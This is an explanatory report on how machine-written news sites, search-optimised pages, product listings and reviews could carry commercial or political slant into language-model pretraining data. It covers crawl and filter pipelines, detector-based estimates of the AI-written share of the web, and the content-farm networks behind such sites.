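# Machine-written websites, product listings and reviews as sources of slant in AI training data

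## How a web page becomes training text

A large language model learns to write by predicting text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. Each training step slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the public web as the largest source of pretraining text and estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. Much of what later models train on may therefore be machine-written, meaning that an earlier model produced it wholly or mainly. If this text consistently favours a product, a company or a political side, later models could learn the same bias. How likely that is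 depends in part on how much of the text gets from web pages into a training corpus.

A web page can also influence a chatbot's answer without being used in training. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and copy passages from the pages they find into the model's input. This live retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so a page stops influencing answers once the search no longer finds it. To influence a model through training, a page has to pass a series of filters, and months or years may go by before a model trains on it. Whatever the model learns from it then stays in the weights, even after the owner deletes the page. The discussion below covers only training.

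### Four routes and two origins of slant

Four kinds of machine-written text have an obvious commercial or political use, and each could introduce slant into training data. Machine-written news sites publish articles that look like journalism. They are often content farms, which produce cheap articles in bulk to gain advertising money, search traffic or influence. Search-optimised pages, such as how-to guides and "best of" product lists, exist mainly to rank in search results. Product listings are the titles and descriptions that sellers post on online marketplaces. Reviews appear beneath those listings, or on separate review sites, under the names of supposed customers.

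Slant means a consistent lean towards one product, company, party or state across many documents. A single glowing review is not slant, and neither are a thousand spread evenly across rival brands.

Some slant is intended, as when a mattress company orders two hundred articles praising its own mattress or a government runs a news site to promote its foreign policy. Other slant comes from the model that writes the page. When the owner of a small website has no favourite mattress and asks a model to list the best ones, the model has to name some brands. If it tends to name the same few, every owner who makes the same request publishes the same preference without meaning to. Visokay and colleagues say more generally that earlier models increasingly shape the conventions, style and norms of newer ones, but they measured how common machine-written text is and did not look for preferences in it.

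Intended slant should partly cancel out when rival sellers each order praise for themselves. Slant from the habits of one widely used model should accumulate instead, because it would run in the same direction on thousands of unrelated sites. An investigator would find no advertiser or ministry behind it.

### One page, step by step

A model writes a page called "The ten best air fryers" for the owner of a small website. Before the page can become training text, a crawler has to collect it. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and stores what it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has collected pages this way since 2008 and offers the archive for free. It completes a snapshot of the web roughly once a month, according to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, and takes in only publicly accessible pages, so sites behind a paywall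 or login are probably underrepresented. The September 2026 snapshot holds 2.17 billion pages. The crawler obeys the instructions site owners leave in a file named robots.txt. It gives priority to addresses near the core of the web's network of links, so an air fryer page on a site that nobody links to may be collected late or not at all.

The archive keeps the page as raw HTML, including the menu, cookie notice, advertisements and footer. An extraction program is then meant to keep only the main text. Common Crawl supplies its own text-only version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it retained too much menu text and boilerplate, so they ran a dedicated extractor on the raw pages instead. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, tested how the extraction method affects the finished model by training otherwise identical models on the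 output of three methods. The models trained on text from the two dedicated extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5 on a set of 22 tasks, while the model trained on Common Crawl's text-only version scored 20.7.

A language filter comes next. FineWeb, the corpus that Penedo and colleagues built, keeps a page if a small classifier gives it a score of at least 0.65 for English. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of all documents pass. Rule-based filters then remove pages based on countable features. FineWeb drops a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, these three rules removed about 22% of tokens in a test on one snapshot. An air fryer guide written in full paragraphs would probably pass them, but a bare table of wattages and capacities might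 fail all three.

Deduplication removes exact copies and near-copies, which programs find by comparing short runs of words across documents. If fifty sites carry the same air fryer article under different headers, deduplication may leave only one copy.

A quality classifier then scores the remaining pages by how closely they resemble examples of good text. For the corpus DCLM-baseline, Li and colleagues kept only the top-scoring 10% of documents at this step, because cut-offs of 15% and 20% produced worse models. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, keeps pages that score at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 for educational value, which leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 9%.

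Finally, the corpus builder decides how often the model will see each page. Many corpora give every surviving document the same weight, but recent ones often do not. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, sorts web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. In the report's example, the builders discard the lowest 40% of pages by quality and repeat the top 5% seven times. They also choose how much of each topic to include, and raise the share of science, mathematics and software well above its natural level on the web. *K2-V2* (2025), on another open model, instead gives a web document more weight the more duplicates it originally had. Documents with a handful of copies get a weight of 3, and those with more than a thousand get a weight of 10. Under that rule, a widely copied text can gain weight even though deduplication has removed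 the copies.

Builders do not all follow this order. FineWeb applies some of its rules before deduplication and some after. Selection can also start during the crawl. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Craw4LLM, a system that predicts how useful a page will be for pretraining and fetches the promising addresses first. It reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while crawling 21% of the addresses.

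None of these steps tests whether the guide treats the ten air fryers fairly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, point out that curation pipelines rest on the strong assumption that a document's surface quality reflects its content. A filter that measures punctuation, repetition or resemblance to a textbook can remove slanted text only when that text also happens to be poorly written.

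### How much of the web is left

The Olmo 3 team reports starting with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024. Rule-based and language filters left 38.8 billion, deduplication left 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion contributed at least one token to the final training mix. That is about one in eighty of the original documents, although the starting figure counts every capture of the same page separately.

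Different pipelines can keep very different shares of the same raw material. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the Chinese company Meituan that reduced 184.9 billion documents to 6.4 billion before a final round of sampling. At one stage, with 39.1 billion documents, traditional filtering thresholds would have kept 32.6%, while the team's own looser thresholds kept 87.3%. A page's chance of survival therefore depends on the pipeline as much as on the page, and a rate measured on one corpus can't be assumed to hold for another. These rates are also averages over the whole web, and fake reviews may survive at a quite different rate from news articles.

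### Public corpora and private ones

Researchers can study these steps because several groups have released both their corpora and the methods used to build them. Five of these corpora appear repeatedly in the literature. The figures below come from the papers on FineWeb, DCLM-baseline and Olmo 3.

| Corpus | Raw material | Approximate size | Main method of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | One Common Crawl snapshot from 2019 | 172 billion tokens | Rules about lines, words and punctuation |
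| FineWeb | 96 snapshots | 15 trillion tokens | Rules that the builders tested one by one in training runs |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | 1.3 trillion tokens | Classifier for educational value |
| DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl data from before 2023 | 3.8 trillion tokens | Classifier that keeps the top 10% |
| Dolma (version 3, for Olmo 3) | 104 snapshots up to the end of 2024, plus academic papers, code and other sources | 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 4.5 trillion from general web pages | Rules, then selection and repetition by topic and quality |

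The dates in the second column limit what these corpora can show about machine-written text. C4 predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 by more than three years, and DCLM-baseline ends almost immediately after it. A survival rate from either corpus therefore mostly reflects how the pipeline treated human writing. Measuring how it treats machine-written pages requires running newer pages through the same filters.

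Commercial developers disclose far less. Penedo and colleagues write that companies often treat their curation methods as trade secrets, and that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Li and colleagues found that even companies that released their models, such as those behind Llama, Mistral and Gemma, kept the training sets private and offered coarse descriptions at best. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), developers of proprietary models usually share a few basic facts, such as the data's cutoff date, the number of tokens or the main sources.

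Companies do use the public recipes. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that SK Telecom, a South Korean company, drew the English web text for a recent model mainly from Nemotron-CC, a public corpus that the chip maker NVIDIA built from Common Crawl, and added FineWeb2 for other languages. Other commercial pipelines presumably follow a similar outline, but their thresholds, and so the share of each kind of page they keep, remain unknown.

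### Counting slanted tokens

The steps combine into a simple sum, which makes it possible to compare the four routes:

**Training tokens from a route = tokens published × share crawled × share extracted × share left after deduplication × share passing quality filters × repetitions in training**

The share passing quality filters covers the language filter, the rules and the classifier together. Each share is a fraction of the text left by the previous step, so a route that loses most of its text to extraction has little left for the classifier to score. Repetitions are averaged over the surviving text and include extra copies that a pipeline keeps by design. For example, FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately, so a page that stays online for a year can enter the corpus several times.

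A second multiplication gives the slanted part:

**Slanted tokens = training tokens from the route × net share leaning one way**

The net share is the share of tokens that lean towards a given product, company or side, minus the share that lean against it. If 35% of the text favours one brand and 15% disparages it, the net share is 0.2.

In an invented example, a route publishes 1,000 million tokens. A crawler collects 30% of them, extraction keeps 60% of those, deduplication leaves 80% of what remains, and the quality filters pass 10% of that. If training uses each surviving token once, 1,000 million × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 14.4 million tokens reach training. With a net lean of 0.2, about 2.9 million of them count as slanted.

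Because the factors are multiplied together, the volume of text on the web can be a poor guide to the amount used in training. In the same invented case, suppose quality filters passed 0.3 of the text and the passing text was then repeated three times. The total would be 129.6 million tokens, nine times the earlier total, even though the published text was the same. A small route whose text mostly passes the classifier could supply more training tokens than a large route whose text is mostly rejected.

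Studies of curation often count documents, but models train on tokens, and the two counts can differ widely. Between Olmo 3's deduplicated web pool and its final mix, the number of documents fell to 33% of its earlier level, while the number of tokens fell only to 55%, including repeats of the best pages. Long documents also contribute more tokens than short ones, which matters when one route consists of two-line reviews and another of two-thousand-word guides.

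The net lean also has to be calculated from the text that survives. Suppose, in another invented example, that all machine-written air fryer guides are equally long, and that half favour one brand and half favour its rival. The net lean of the published text is zero. If the guides for the first brand happen to be better structured, a quality filter might keep three of them for every two of the others, which would give the surviving text a net lean of 0.2 towards that brand.

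## How much of the crawled web is machine-written

Estimates of the machine-written share of web text range from 10% to 50% across four studies from 2026. Much of this range comes from differences in what the studies count. One covers every sizeable page in a snapshot, while another covers only newly published articles. All four rely on AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text and sometimes make mistakes. None of the studies sorts pages into news sites, search-optimised pages, product listings and reviews, so they show the general level of machine-written text but give only indirect evidence of how much each category contributes.

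### An estimate for the whole crawl

Visokay and colleagues sampled all 71 snapshots that Common Crawl released between January 2019 and August 2026. They first sorted the domains (registered site names) into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the other domains linking to a site. The top tier holds only about 900 domains, so a plain random sample would have caught few pages from the most linked-to sites. From each snapshot they drew up to 20,000 domains and then a random set of pages within each domain, 5.1 million pages in all. They then reweighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the snapshot.

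A page was eligible only if an extraction program recovered at least 500 characters (about 80 English words) of main text from it. About 58% of all captures met this condition. The estimate therefore covers text that a crawler collected and an extractor could recover, before any deduplication or quality filtering.

An estimated 23.6% of crawled pages were written or edited by a model as of August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. Because these figures include pages that a model only edited, the share that a model wrote wholly or mainly must be lower. The figures also vary widely between kinds of page.

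| Kind of page, August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most linked-to sites | 11.6% |
| Least linked-to sites | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| 150 to 299 words | 16.7% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

Language, length and link position do not fully explain the differences between domain types. When the team gave every domain type the same mix of all three, the machine-written share was still 26.4% for .com, compared with 7.5% for .gov and 7.0% for .edu.

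The figures for length matter most for training because long pages supply more tokens. Machine-written text probably makes up a larger share of the crawl's tokens than of its pages. Some of the difference between short and long pages may be an artefact, because detectors tend to miss more machine-written text in short passages and the team assumed that they miss the same proportion at every length.

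### Three narrower counts

Pew Research Center took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. It ran each page's body text through Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram. Visokay and colleagues also used it as their main detector. The detector scores a text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written), and Pew flagged any page that scored 0.2 or more.

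In the July 2026 snapshot, Pew Research Center flagged 10% of all pages and 35% of pages published since the release of ChatGPT. The 35% figure is based on the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date in their code, which Pew warns are not a random subset of the web.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive, a separate non-profit collection of old web pages. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to sample 10,000 addresses that the archive had captured for the first time, with no more than one from any site. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words and ran that paragraph through Pangram's commercial detector. By the first half of 2025, the detector classified about 35% of these pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The paper calls them newly published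 websites, but each is a single newly archived page, which may belong to a site that has existed for years. The study also found a more positive tone in the machine-written pages, which is relevant to commercial slant.

The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which the digital marketing firm Graphite released in May 2026. Graphite selected 55,400 English articles and listicles (articles written as lists) from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran each through three commercial detectors and averaged the results. Primarily AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release, 49.6% by the first quarter of 2025, and 49.9% a year later.

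This levelling-off contradicts some earlier forecasts. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

| Study | What it counts | Minimum text | Detector | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, every language | 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram, plus a second detector for English; corrected for error | 23.6% (August 2026) |
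| Pew Research Center | All English pages | None stated | Open Pangram; uncorrected | 10% (July 2026) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site | A paragraph of 100 words | Pangram v3; uncorrected | About 35% (first half of 2025) |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | 100 words | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 49.9% (first quarter of 2026) |

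### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference between estimates comes from the age of the pages counted. A page from 2015 that is still online can appear in every new snapshot, and no language model wrote it. Estimates of the machine-written share are therefore lower for all pages than for new ones. Pew's two figures show this difference within a single snapshot, although dated pages probably also include more articles and blog posts than the web at large.

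Estimates also depend on whether a study counts sites or pages. Dolezal and colleagues took at most one page per site, so a site with 100,000 pages had no more influence on their result than a site with ten. Pew counts pages, as do Visokay and colleagues, so large sites weigh more in their results. If machine-written text is more common on small and little-known sites, as the figures by link position suggest, counting one page per site should raise the estimate.

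Graphite also counts a narrower kind of text. It included only pages that had article markup and that its own classifier identified as articles, which leaves out home pages, shop pages and forums. Its figure of one half therefore comes closest of the four to measuring news sites and search-optimised pages, but it can't be applied to the web as a whole.

The studies also treat partly machine-written text differently. Graphite counts an article only if most of it appears to be AI-written or AI-assisted, while the other three also count pages with lighter AI editing. This may make little difference for articles, since Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of Graphite's sample and GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed. But those figures could also be low because detectors miss mixed text. Graphite did not test them on machine drafts that a person had rewritten, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken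 human writers online* (2026) notes that many articles are no longer written purely by a person or a model.

Reviews are almost entirely missing from these counts. Visokay and colleagues note that their 500-character minimum excludes standalone reviews. It also excludes product listings with only a line or two of description. A page that gathers many short reviews can meet the minimum, but the detector then classifies the page as a whole.

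Graphite's plateau and the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues report seem to conflict. The machine-written share of all pages can rise while the share of new articles holds steady, because new pages keep replacing old ones, but that rise should slow over time. If new pages replaced a tenth of the web each year and half of the new pages were machine-written, an overall share of 10% would rise by four percentage points in a year, while a share of 30% would rise by only two.

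The faster growth must therefore come from somewhere else. Publishers may be adding pages more quickly than before, or the growth may be in pages that Graphite leaves out, such as those of small businesses and shops. Site owners may also be using models to rewrite pages that were already online. None of the four studies separates these explanations. If growth outside articles is the main cause, product listings and business pages will make up more of future crawls than the article figures suggest.

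### Correcting for detector error

A detector can miss machine-written text or wrongly flag text that a person wrote. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags. Specificity is the share of human-written texts that it does not flag, so a specificity of 0.99 means that it wrongly flags one in every hundred human-written texts.

The share of pages that a detector flags combines correct flags and false alarms:

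**Flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

**True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 10% of pages. The true share of machine-written pages is then (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.69, or about 13%. Out of 1,000 pages, about 130 would be machine-written. The detector would catch 91 of them and wrongly flag about 9 of the 870 human-written pages, for a total of 100 flags.

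The correction can also lower the figure. With the same sensitivity but a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, the 10% would fall to about 8%. A raw flag rate therefore means little without both error rates, which have to come from different kinds of evidence.

#### False alarms

Visokay and colleagues measured how often their detectors mistake human writing for machine writing by running them on 30 web snapshots from January 2019 to December 2021, before the models behind ChatGPT existed. Earlier models had produced a little web text by then, but the team treated the amount as negligible and counted every flag as a false alarm. The old pages come from the same archive as the new ones, so they have the same kinds of menus, templates and odd formatting, which a benchmark of clean essays would lack.

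The team had set Open Pangram to a false-alarm rate of 1% on benchmark text, but the detector flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. False alarms clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates trigger them. The false-alarm rate was 5.2% on .com and 2.2% on .edu, so a single correction for the whole web would have distorted the comparison between them. The team instead estimated specificity separately for each combination of language, length, domain type and link position.

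To check that Open Pangram's flags on the old pages were errors, the researchers ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 pages that Open Pangram had flagged.

Graphite ran a similar test on a smaller scale. Its three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 pre-ChatGPT articles as machine-written. False-positive rates are probably lower for articles than for the crawl as a whole because articles contain more continuous prose.

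#### Missed machine-written text

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a set of ordinary web pages with reliable records of which ones a model wrote, so researchers have to use collections generated for the purpose. Open Pangram caught 72% of fully machine-written texts in one large English collection, but only 36% of those in other languages. For those languages, correcting for missed texts nearly triples each additional percentage point flagged and magnifies any error. The estimate for pages without English therefore ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% depending on modelling choices, while the English-only estimate stays between 32.2% and 33.6%.

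Graphite reports far better detection. On average, its detectors missed less than 2% of the articles Graphite had generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With error rates that low, the correction would change its 49.9% estimate by only about 0.3 percentage points. But the test articles were unedited output from a single procedure, while publishers use many prompts and often revise the results. If the detectors miss more of that text, more than half of new articles are machine-written.

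#### How firm the 24% is

The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% covers sampling error and uncertainty about the detectors' error rates, but not uncertainty about the structure of the statistical model. Across 15 versions of the model that allow the error rates to change after 2021, the estimate stays between 22.3% and 24.2%. All 15 assume that the rates changed once and then stayed constant.

In a small pilot, Visokay and colleagues instead let specificity drift gradually. The estimate for the latest snapshots then fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not determine from the data how much drift was right, because after 2021 a rise in flags can mean more machine-written text or more false alarms, and there is no set of pages known to be human-written that would distinguish the two. They therefore describe the latest level as conditional on their assumption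 about specificity.

The 24% figure depends mostly on one detector, Open Pangram, because the second, Binoculars, contributed little. Binoculars looks for unusually predictable wording, and it performed close to chance on real web pages. In the most recent snapshots, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

The other three studies also use detectors from the same company, so agreement among the studies is weaker confirmation than it seems. Only Graphite's study also uses other companies' detectors, and all three of its detectors show a similar trend.

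### The gap between 10% and 32.8%

The two figures for all English pages are the hardest to reconcile. Pew reports 10% for July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues report 32.8% for August. Both used Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl, and both figures are meant to weight the archive by page. Neither the weighting nor the one-month difference can explain a threefold gap.

Part of the difference may come from which pages count as English. The 32.8% covers pages on which Common Crawl detected only English. Including bilingual pages, weighted by their number, lowers the figure to about 28%. If Pew's sample included many such pages, this would explain about five points of the difference.

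Detector error accounts for a little more. Pew did not correct its figure for this error, and correcting it with the illustrative error rates used above raises it from 10% to 13%.

The choice of pages could matter more. Visokay and colleagues exclude pages with under 500 characters of main text, and Pew Research Center states no such minimum. If English pages resemble the whole archive, about 42% of Pew's sample would fall below that minimum. If none of those short pages contained machine-written text, the corrected 13% for the full sample would equal about 22% of the longer pages. Some short pages surely do contain it, so 22% is a generous estimate, and it is still about ten points below 32.8%.

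The rest of the gap may come from how each team applied the detector. Pew ran it on the whole body text, including menus and footers, whereas Visokay and colleagues ran it on extracted main text. The two teams also used different cut-offs. Pew's version flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the other team's flagged 4.5%, or roughly 3% if each link tier is weighted by its number of pages. A test that raises more false alarms usually also catches more machine-written text, so Pew's version may have missed more of it. Under the same assumptions as before, the whole gap would close if Pew's version caught 48% of machine-written pages.

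Neither study reports that rate, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram's commercial detector gave the same scores to articles in plain text and in HTML, which counts against the idea that page clutter hides machine-written text. But they did not test the free version, and an HTML wrapper is not the same as a long menu. Pew's overall shares were reasonably close to those from another commercial version, but Pew had chosen its cut-off to match that version, which explains some of the agreement.

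Visokay and colleagues address the discrepancy by calculating that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English captures if they counted every page and skipped text extraction. They write that this range brackets Pew's figure of 10%, which is actually below it. The two methods sections make a gap of this kind understandable, but they don't establish how large it should be.

The 32.8% figure is probably more relevant to training data than Pew's lower one. Corpus builders also extract the main text and discard many very short pages, so their raw material is more like the sample behind the 32.8%.

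### Where the growth came from

The two least linked-to tiers account for 78.8% of the increase between December 2021 and August 2026. They contain 99% of domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a French roofing contractor and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The top tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard.

The two tiers that supplied four-fifths of the growth hold 70.5% of eligible pages, so they would have supplied most of it even if the machine-written share had risen equally in every tier. But the share rose faster there, by 24.0 percentage points against 16.0 in the other four tiers. False alarms can't explain that difference, because Open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9% of the old English pages in the top tier and less than 3% in the bottom two. An uncorrected count would therefore have made the gap look smaller.

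The amount of machine-written text in a corpus therefore depends on how much of the poorly linked part of the web its builder includes. A corpus drawn only from the top tier would start with 11.6% of its pages machine-written or machine-edited, compared with 27.5% for one drawn only from the bottom tier.

It also affects the kind of slant to expect. A rabbit breeder and a roofing contractor have no common product to promote, so if their pages lean the same way, the most likely cause is that the owners used similar models. But a poorly linked site may instead belong to a content farm, whose operator can spread articles over hundreds of obscure domains. Link position alone can't distinguish those domains from the sites of unrelated owners. Telling them apart takes evidence about whole sites, such as DeGenTWeb provides.

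## Machine-written news sites and search pages

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) presents a system of the same name that classifies whole websites instead of single pages. The system looks for sites where a language model wrote most or all of the informational prose, such as news articles, how-to guides and descriptions of services. It excludes sites whose owners wrote the text and then had a model polish it, so its definition is narrower than that of Visokay and colleagues, who also count pages that a model only edited.

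### Fifteen pages per site

DeGenTWeb relies on Binoculars, the detector that Visokay and colleagues found close to chance on ordinary web pages. To compensate, DeGenTWeb discards pages with too little original English prose and combines the scores of 15 pages from each site. If a single source wrote the whole site, correct scores should outnumber wrong ones across that many pages. A simple linear classifier then classifies the site using the nine deciles of its 15 scores (the values that divide the ranked scores into tenths).

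The team trained and tested the classifier on sites whose authorship they knew. They took 10,000 human-written sites that Common Crawl had archived in October 2014. They then had eight models replace the main text on 1,172 of these sites, working only from short descriptions of the original pages. They also built 84 sites with the AI website builders Wix and B12.

In nine out of ten test runs, the system wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the rewritten ones. It missed between 2% and 3% of the Wix and B12 sites. With one page per site instead of 15, it missed about 15% of the rewritten sites.

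The false-positive rate has to be very low because most sites are still human-written. If 5% of sites were machine-written and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about one in six flagged sites would be a mistake. With a 0.12% false-positive rate, about one in 45 would be. The rate of missed sites is less certain because the team generated every machine-written test site itself, mostly with models that Binoculars could still recognise.

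### Growth, and a dip after mid-2025

The team then sampled nearly 1.3 million sites that Common Crawl had archived between January 2020 and July 2026. About 117,000 of them had 15 suitable pages, so the results describe sites with a fair amount of English prose, not the web as a whole. DeGenTWeb classified 7.3% of these sites as machine-written.

The share was much higher among newer sites. The team dated each site by the earliest capture among its sampled pages. Of the sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022, 2.0% were machine-written, compared with 25.0% for the first half of 2025. The share dipped in the second half of 2025 and was 20.9% for January to July 2026. In their abstract, He and Govindan present this last figure as a share of all sites archived in those months, but under their dating method it covers only the 2,839 sites that first appeared then.

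The dip may be a failure of detection. Wix overhauled its site builder in September 2026, and DeGenTWeb flagged none of the 67 sites the team made with the new version. The team also rebuilt seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. DeGenTWeb missed every site from five of these models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and up to 86% of those from Claude Sonnet 5.5. It missed between 0% and 29% of those from the other three, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

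When the team replaced Binoculars with Pangram's commercial detector, the system caught all 67 of the new Wix sites. But checking 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The team kept the cheaper detector and treats the resulting shares as lower bounds.

He and Govindan speculate that the spread of newer models explains the dip, which fits 2026 better than 2025 because the five models that the system missed completely came out after the dip began. However, a site that first appeared in late 2025 may have added pages with them later. Graphite, using detectors that do recognise recent models, found that the machine-written share of new articles was flat over roughly the same period. Real growth may therefore have slowed while detection got worse.

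The dip is probably not due to chance alone, since the margin of error on 2,839 sites is only about ±1.5 percentage points. But a site that appeared in 2026 had at most seven months to accumulate 15 suitable pages in the archive, so these sites may be unusually prolific or well linked, which makes them hard to compare with older ones.

### Machine-written pages in search results

Search-optimised pages earn money only if people find them, so the team measured how often machine-written sites appear in search results. Between February and August 2025, it ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing, using article titles from the instruction site wikiHow. At least one of the first ten results led to a machine-written site for 43.8% of the queries, and at least one of the first 20 did for 63.5%. Of the 18,169 sites in the results that had enough suitable pages, 13.6% were machine-written.

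Bing ranked these sites almost as high as other sites, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11. Their share was higher in the search results than in the crawl sample, but the searches all date from 2025 while the crawl sample reaches back to 2020, so the difference does not mean that Bing favours machine-written text.

### What the sites earn

In the crawl sample, 79.6% of machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 59.9% of other sites. The team inferred incentives from advertisements and affiliate links, which pay a site's owner a commission when a reader buys something through them. They also had a language model classify each site's purpose. The breakdown below uses the team's counts for the crawl and search samples combined.

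| Kind of site | Share of machine-written sites | Share of other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Business selling a service | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| Editorial site | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Online shop | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Affiliate site | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Online software service | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Personal or organisational site | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Other | 5.7% | 8.4% |

The largest group includes plumbers, heating contractors and clinics whose sites mainly give contact details and take appointments. Like the roofing contractor and the rabbit breeder, they have no common product to promote. Editorial and affiliate sites, which make up 39% of the total, are the closest to the news sites and search-optimised pages that could carry a broader slant. An affiliate site has a reason to recommend whatever pays commission. An editorial site funded by advertising earns the same whichever air fryer it recommends, so a consistent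 preference there is more likely to come from the model that wrote the articles.

Machine-written sites seem to earn their money from one-off visits. They carry Google AdSense advertisements more often than other sites (16.9% against 12.1%) but appear less often in more selective advertising networks (3.7% against 6.3%). Only 3.1% ask for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites.

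Advertising on machine-written news sites is often programmatic, meaning that automated systems place it without regard to a site's quality. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, reports that 141 major brands advertised on low-quality machine-written sites within two months. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* adds that such sites appear in Google News and Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, and that Google probably often profits from them through AdSense.

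The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has tracked machine-written news sites since early 2024. He told Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, that search-optimisation professionals launched most of them, at first to reach readers through Discover. Some earn hundreds or thousands of dollars a day this way. According to Manach, two publishers made over $2 million in three months from one English-language site.

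He also said that two of the largest French news publishers, which themselves rely heavily on generative AI, now sell branded content designed to get clients mentioned by chatbots. The trade calls this generative engine optimisation. It has a more direct link to slant than advertising-funded content farms do, because clients pay the publishers to favour them, whereas a content farm only needs visitors.

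Content farms publish false stories about companies. NewsGuard cites a site called News 24, which claimed in October 2025 that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship, although the company was not a sponsor. Manach found articles that falsely accused French hypermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat. Such stories can hurt a business, but neither Manach nor NewsGuard reports that the sites consistently target one company, and the operators seem to publish whatever attracts clicks.

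### Many sites, few owners

Sites that look unrelated sometimes earn ad revenue for the same account. He and Govindan grouped sites that shared an AdSense identifier or an affiliate tag, and found that 17.3% of machine-written sites with an AdSense identifier shared it with another site, compared with 8.8% for other sites. The largest group is 18 editorial sites on subjects such as recipes, home and lifestyle, which share one AdSense account and hold over 290,000 posts in total. Each site covers a single narrow keyword, such as eggs, and attributes every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

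Counting sites could understate how much text this operation adds to a training corpus. Its 18 sites could supply hundreds of thousands of documents, and one model may have written them all from the same instructions.

Another group consists of 32 nearly identical sites built on the same source code. They carry no advertisements or affiliate links, and look at first like hobby blogs about jewellery, science or lifestyle. But they all link to sites in SAPE, a Russian network through which site owners buy links to improve their search rankings, and the articles appear to exist only to surround those links. Crawlers can collect these pages even though readers may never see them.

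Ownership is even more concentrated in Manach's figures for France. He has identified about 15,000 machine-written news sites in French, and says fewer than 300 publishers, mostly individuals or tiny firms, launched over 75% of them. About 100 of these publishers run networks of more than 20 sites. He relies on ownership records, shared advertising accounts and implausibly productive authors, and avoids AI-text detectors because he considers them too error-prone. His method is well suited to finding networks but may miss isolated sites, which would make ownership look more concentrated than it is.

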